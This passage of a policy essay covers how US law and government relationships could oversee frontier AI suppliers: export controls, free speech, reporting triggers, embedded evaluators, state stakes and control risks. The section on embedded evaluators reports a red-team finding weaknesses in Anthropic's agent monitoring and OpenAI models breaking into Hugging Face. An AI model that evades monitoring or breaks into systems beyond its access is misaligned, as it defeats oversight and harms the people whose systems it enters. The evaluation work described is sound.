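| Purchasing laws | Refusing or excluding a supplier | Covers only government business |

Export controls come closest to giving the government power over AI releases, and they have some of the weakest procedural protections. Congress exempted most decisions under export control law from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but it has more trouble arguing that they weighed the evidence badly.

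The Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive practices is useful for overseeing AI suppliers, because a company that publishes a safety framework and ignores it may be deceiving its customers. Disclosure laws give the agency more public commitments to check.

The lack of authority also limits what the administration can do about state laws. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some state rules conflict with federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Only Congress can override a state law unless a court finds that it conflicts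 with an existing federal one.

### Free speech and fair procedure

The First Amendment limits Congress's power to license AI models, but it's unclear how far its protection of speech covers AI. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech. A year earlier, judges on another appeals court had found that export licensing of encryption code unlawfully restrained speech, but that court withdrew the ruling before rehearing the case. People write and read source code to exchange ideas, but they don't read model weights that way, so the argument for protecting weights as speech is weaker.

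A model's answers look more like speech, and users have some right to receive information. But in 2025, early in a case about a chatbot and a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida wasn't yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Higher courts haven't settled the question.

If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken, and courts are very suspicious of those. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed licensing only if the censor decides quickly, goes to court to stop a film, and proves its case there. For permits that don't depend on content, such as those for events in a park, the Court has required less, mainly clear standards and access to judicial review.

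A law that restricts a model because it can break into hospital networks is much more likely to succeed than one that restricts it for spreading misinformation. Officials can apply the first law by looking at what the model does, without having to judge ideas as the second would require. Legislators would therefore be wise to define dangerous abilities narrowly and leave out political content.

Disclosure rules raise the same problem to a lesser degree. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A report on whether a model can exploit security holes is more factual, so the state AI laws are probably easier to defend in court, but a supplier could still challenge them.

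Delay is the main procedural risk in an approval system like MONITOR's. If a model can't be released until officials approve it, they can block it by doing nothing. A deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval would push them to decide, but would allow a dangerous model to be released if CAISI ran short of staff. A better rule might let officials extend the deadline once, for a stated reason, after which they would have to ask a judge for more time. FRONTIER's emergency orders have fewer problems of this kind, since release is lawful by default and each order expires.

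### Where access appears in the laws

These laws mention access, but it seldom determines a supplier's duties. In California, and under FRONTIER's July text, a developer that offers a model to outsiders must publish a report, and the same report is due whether the model is open to ten vetted hospitals or to everyone. The EU's designation criteria include the number of business users, but not who they are or what they can do with the model. The Kill Switch bill covers only systems that are offered to third parties and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would not cover a dangerous model that its developer gave away.

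FRONTIER's definition of a "substantial modification" comes closest to an access trigger. It includes a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or letting users retrain it, when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must then publish a new report, even if the model itself is the same. The bill also lets a developer postpone the public report on a confidential release made for security reasons if it sends the report to the Commerce Department. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected partners might have qualified if its terms had required confidentiality.

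Both provisions change only what a developer has to report and when. Neither allows a wider release if the supplier vets its users well, or requires stronger safeguards if it doesn't vet them. In the laws in force and the FRONTIER text, computation and company size mostly determine who has duties, though measured ability matters in a few places. None of these texts bases a supplier's duties on the combination of what a model can do and who can use it.

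## Should governments and suppliers be bound more closely as capabilities grow?

Under today's contracts and laws, suppliers run their own laboratories and officials mostly see what those laboratories produce. As models become more dangerous, a government might want inspectors inside the laboratories, background checks on staff, shares in the company or an AI project of its own. Reports and inspections are worth having before a model becomes dangerous, and a few models probably need much better protection against theft. The case for a state-led project is weaker than the case for these measures.

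### From vendor to state project

Each relationship in this table adds to the government's powers under the ones above it:

| Relationship | What the government gains | What it costs | What finding would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vendor | A product it can stop buying | Very little, but officials get no warning of danger | The model adds little to what existing tools allow |
| Vendor with agreed testing | An early look at new models | Testers' time; the supplier can withdraw | A model is close to a dangerous threshold |
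| Mandatory reporting and vetted customers | Warnings that don't depend on goodwill, and a say over who gets dangerous abilities | Paperwork, and good uses lost to vetting | A model is over the threshold and ordinary customers could use the dangerous ability |
| Cleared contractor | Protected sites and vetted staff | Expensive security and slower research | A stolen copy would be very dangerous, and the supplier can't keep out a hostile state |
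| Regulated utility | A say over standards, prices and whom the supplier must serve | A large regulator and less competition | Essential services can't manage without one or two suppliers |
| State-led project | Control of development itself | Huge expense and a great concentration of power | Even a private company's internal use is too dangerous, and lesser controls have failed |

A government can have several of these relationships with one company. It could buy an office assistant as any other customer would, while the same company keeps its most dangerous model at a protected site.

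The cleared-contractor relationship is mainly meant to prevent the theft of model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that government agencies help build secure computing sites and test laboratories' defences with realistic attacks. It also suggests that the government share the cost of measures that mainly protect national security. But American security clearances generally go only to citizens, so a developer might have to keep many of its foreign researchers away from its best models.

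A government should treat a supplier as a utility when people depend on it, and tests of dangerous abilities don't measure dependence. If most hospitals relied on one company's model, the government would have reason to require the company to serve them on fair terms, even if the model were harmless. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the Trump administration considered a partial version of this relationship in July 2026. An independent body would vet models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for stockbrokers. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the standards.

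A state-led project is the least likely of the six. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers one very unlikely in the United States because of the cost, the legal obstacles and the government's lack of capacity. It proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, which the companies would join willingly because they could still make a profit. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that even China's government has reason not to take over its laboratories, because a state-owned laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind, and Beijing can already steer companies in other ways.

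An article in the Cairo Review predicts that the United States will go through "soft nationalisation", in which companies stay private but come under increasing state control. Officials would first demand information, then attach conditions to training and release, and finally bring suppliers into classified work. The article lists four things that could speed this up: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The first two are good reasons for closer oversight. Military dependence and a Chinese breakthrough may well have more influence in practice, but neither shows that an American supplier's model endangers the public.

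### Evaluators inside the company

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and two years later independent evaluators began to do something similar. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

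Access like this can reveal things that tests of a finished model can't, such as whether anyone reads the alerts when an internal agent misbehaves. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, to be present continuously, and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive details from the reports but not findings that embarrass it. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the developer's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the board failed to act.

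The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. But because the commitment is voluntary, a company can choose the evaluators, narrow their access or end the arrangement. The SAFE AI Act draft would put government staff in the same role by law. Banks and nuclear plants already have on-site inspectors, so the idea isn't extreme. However, evaluators inside a company see more trade secrets than outside testers do.

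### Would shares give the government control?

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% stakes in the big AI companies and hold them in a public fund. President Trump said he would look into public stakes too. Dolan notes in *Automatic for the people?* that the government already owned 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake whose value had risen from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year. In July, OpenAI was considering giving the government 5% of the company, according to *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of other leading AI companies doing the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

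A small government stake in an AI company would share AI profits with the public but do little for safety. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* reports that the government's Intel stake came without board seats. A government with 5% of an AI company on those terms would learn nothing new about its models and couldn't decide who uses them. It would also have a financial reason to be lenient. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, and a safety delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion. Sanders's plan includes board seats and would give the government real influence, but the conflict of interest would be ten times as large.

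### The closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they need to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Readers don't have to share that view to accept the argument, which assumes only that a government might one day want to stop a dangerous line of development.

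Stopping a model is easiest before anyone has trained it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running it afterwards takes only a few. A developer also can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a trained model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte.

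The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates Barnett cites. After two years, a model that once needed 10^25 operations would need about 10^24 at the slowest rate and about 3 × 10^21 at the fastest. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would miss it in both cases.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose control. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the release of a dangerous model, and another six are difficult to reverse. Nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance, so Barnett wants governments to act early. They would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how people use the chips, and talk to China about verification. Developers would have to report safety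 incidents, their stocks of chips and their models' abilities. Governments could also use resident inspectors.

This is a convincing argument for reporting. Companies will have wasted some staff time if the danger never arrives, but without reports, officials may not know which company has the model if it does. The argument is weaker for some of the hardware measures. Barnett would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing from large cloud companies. This would make chips easier to track but give those companies more power, and Barnett lists AI companies' political influence as one way governments could lose control.

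Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model is also very broad. It includes any model that someone could modify to substantially help develop a dangerous one, which could describe models already on sale. Officials would need a narrower definition before they banned any model.

### When should a developer report?

Hastings-Woodhouse has worked out reporting rules for a US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. The paper takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. The project's technical teams would report to its leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set factor or a model showed an ability on a fixed list. Effective compute counts improvements in efficiency as well as raw computation, so it avoids part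 of the problem with fixed thresholds.

The paper takes its growth factors from companies' safety rules as they stood in 2025. OpenAI retested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, these rules would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. More frequent reports make it less likely that a dangerous ability appears unnoticed between tests, but they take more staff time.

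Hastings-Woodhouse would set the threshold for a report well below the one for a pause. For example, a developer might have to report a model that beats most virologists on written questions, but stop work only if beginners succeeded in a laboratory trial with its help. For urgent cases, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending intelligence warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

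Even junior staff on the project could halt a training run, and increasingly senior people would have to agree to keep it stopped. The board would need a supermajority to let a model pass major checkpoints, such as its first use inside the project.

The three reporting triggers would work just as well for a private supplier that reports to a regulator, so a government can get the warnings without taking over the company.

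### Abuse, capture, secrecy and delay

Closer ties give whoever runs the government more ways to abuse its power. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could block one company's model and approve a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the competitor, or secretly demand political changes to a model's answers. It still thinks the executive may need the power to restrict models temporarily, but it wants Congress to require disclosure, provide access to the courts and perhaps give itself the right to overturn a decision.

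Those protections would work fairly well against an order to withdraw a public model, because the company knows about the order and can sue. They would work badly inside a state-led project, where there may be no outside company to complain and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help only if the president couldn't dismiss its members. The danger of abuse is therefore a much better argument against a state-led project than against mandatory reporting.

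Suppliers can also capture their overseers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector. Officials who lack expertise will tend to accept the companies' account of what is safe. The companies also help write the rules. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Six weeks after the leak, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Anthropic's chief executive again called for a government power to block unsafe models and suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a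 powerful new model to build its successor.

One response is to keep the companies out of the decision. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The FINRA-like plan would do less to prevent capture, because it would give industry a larger role in setting the standards. But a loose relationship doesn't guarantee independence, since a government that only buys models can still become dependent on one supplier. Officials need their own experts and computers, and at least two suppliers they could realistically use.

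Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, because fewer people can check the work at a classified site. Public reports by embedded evaluators would help, and so would a channel for staff to object anonymously. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a representative present staff objections to people outside their chain of command. A government could also classify the details of a dangerous ability but not the fact that it had found one.

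Finally, tight control can keep useful models from people who need them. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes outright state ownership and "soft" forms such as equity stakes, on the grounds that they damage competition and innovation. The Cairo Review argues that every increase in Washington's control over releases makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear losing access. This is a good reason to restrict a model's dangerous abilities instead of the whole model.

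### Preparing society instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put more effort into institutions and less into controlling models. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think governments can rely on keeping models away from dangerous people. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They also want institutions to change. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster than regulators can test them, they would look for ways to speed up testing.

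In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a powerful but ordinary technology. Barnett thinks waiting for clear evidence could be fatal. They disagree mainly about whether AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe before institutions can adapt, and no existing test can settle that.

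They could still agree on much. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to reduce uncertainty, and mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents would reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

### Nine months to prepare

Suppose tests on 1 January show that a new model, without its safeguards, could guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. The developer plans to offer it as a hosted service from 1 April. A foreign developer is nine months behind and will publish the weights of an equally capable model on 1 October. (These dates are invented, and nine months is longer than recent estimates of the lag in cyber abilities.)

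| Relationship | When officials find out | What they could do before October |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vendor | On 1 April or later | Stop using the model, warn laboratories and ask the supplier for changes |
| Vendor with agreed testing | Early March, if testers get 30 days | Ask for better filters before release |
| Mandatory reporting and vetted customers | Early January | Require those filters and limit advanced biology help to vetted laboratories |
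| Cleared contractor | Early January | Move the weights to a protected site and check everyone with access |
| Regulated utility | Early January | Make the supplier serve public vaccine laboratories first, at a fair price |
| State-led project | During training | Stop the work or redirect it to defence |

An ordinary customer would have at most six months to prepare, and a government with agreed testing would have about seven. Mandatory reporting would give the government almost the full nine. Closer relationships would add little warning, but they could make the nine months less likely to end early. If thieves had a 2% chance of stealing the weights each month, the chance of a theft by October would be about 17%. If a protected site cut the monthly chance to 0.5%, the chance by October would fall to about 4%.

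The utility's powers would matter only if the supplier lacked the capacity to serve every laboratory, or charged more than some could pay. A state-led project could decide not to finish the model, but the foreign model would still arrive in October, and vaccine researchers would have lost six months of help, from April to October.

Most of the useful work in those months would have little to do with the supplier. Officials could improve outbreak detection, stock protective equipment, and make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders and customers. They couldn't count on having a new vaccine in time, since even the first covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. Measures that work against many diseases should therefore come first.

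None of the six relationships would let the government stop a foreign developer from publishing its weights. The government could share its test results with that developer's government and ask for a delay, an exchange of the kind Barnett recommends between the United States and China. A three-month delay would add as much time as moving from an ordinary vendor relationship to mandatory reporting would. Once the foreign weights were public, vetting the American model's customers would prevent very little, so officials should plan from the start to review the vetting requirement in October.
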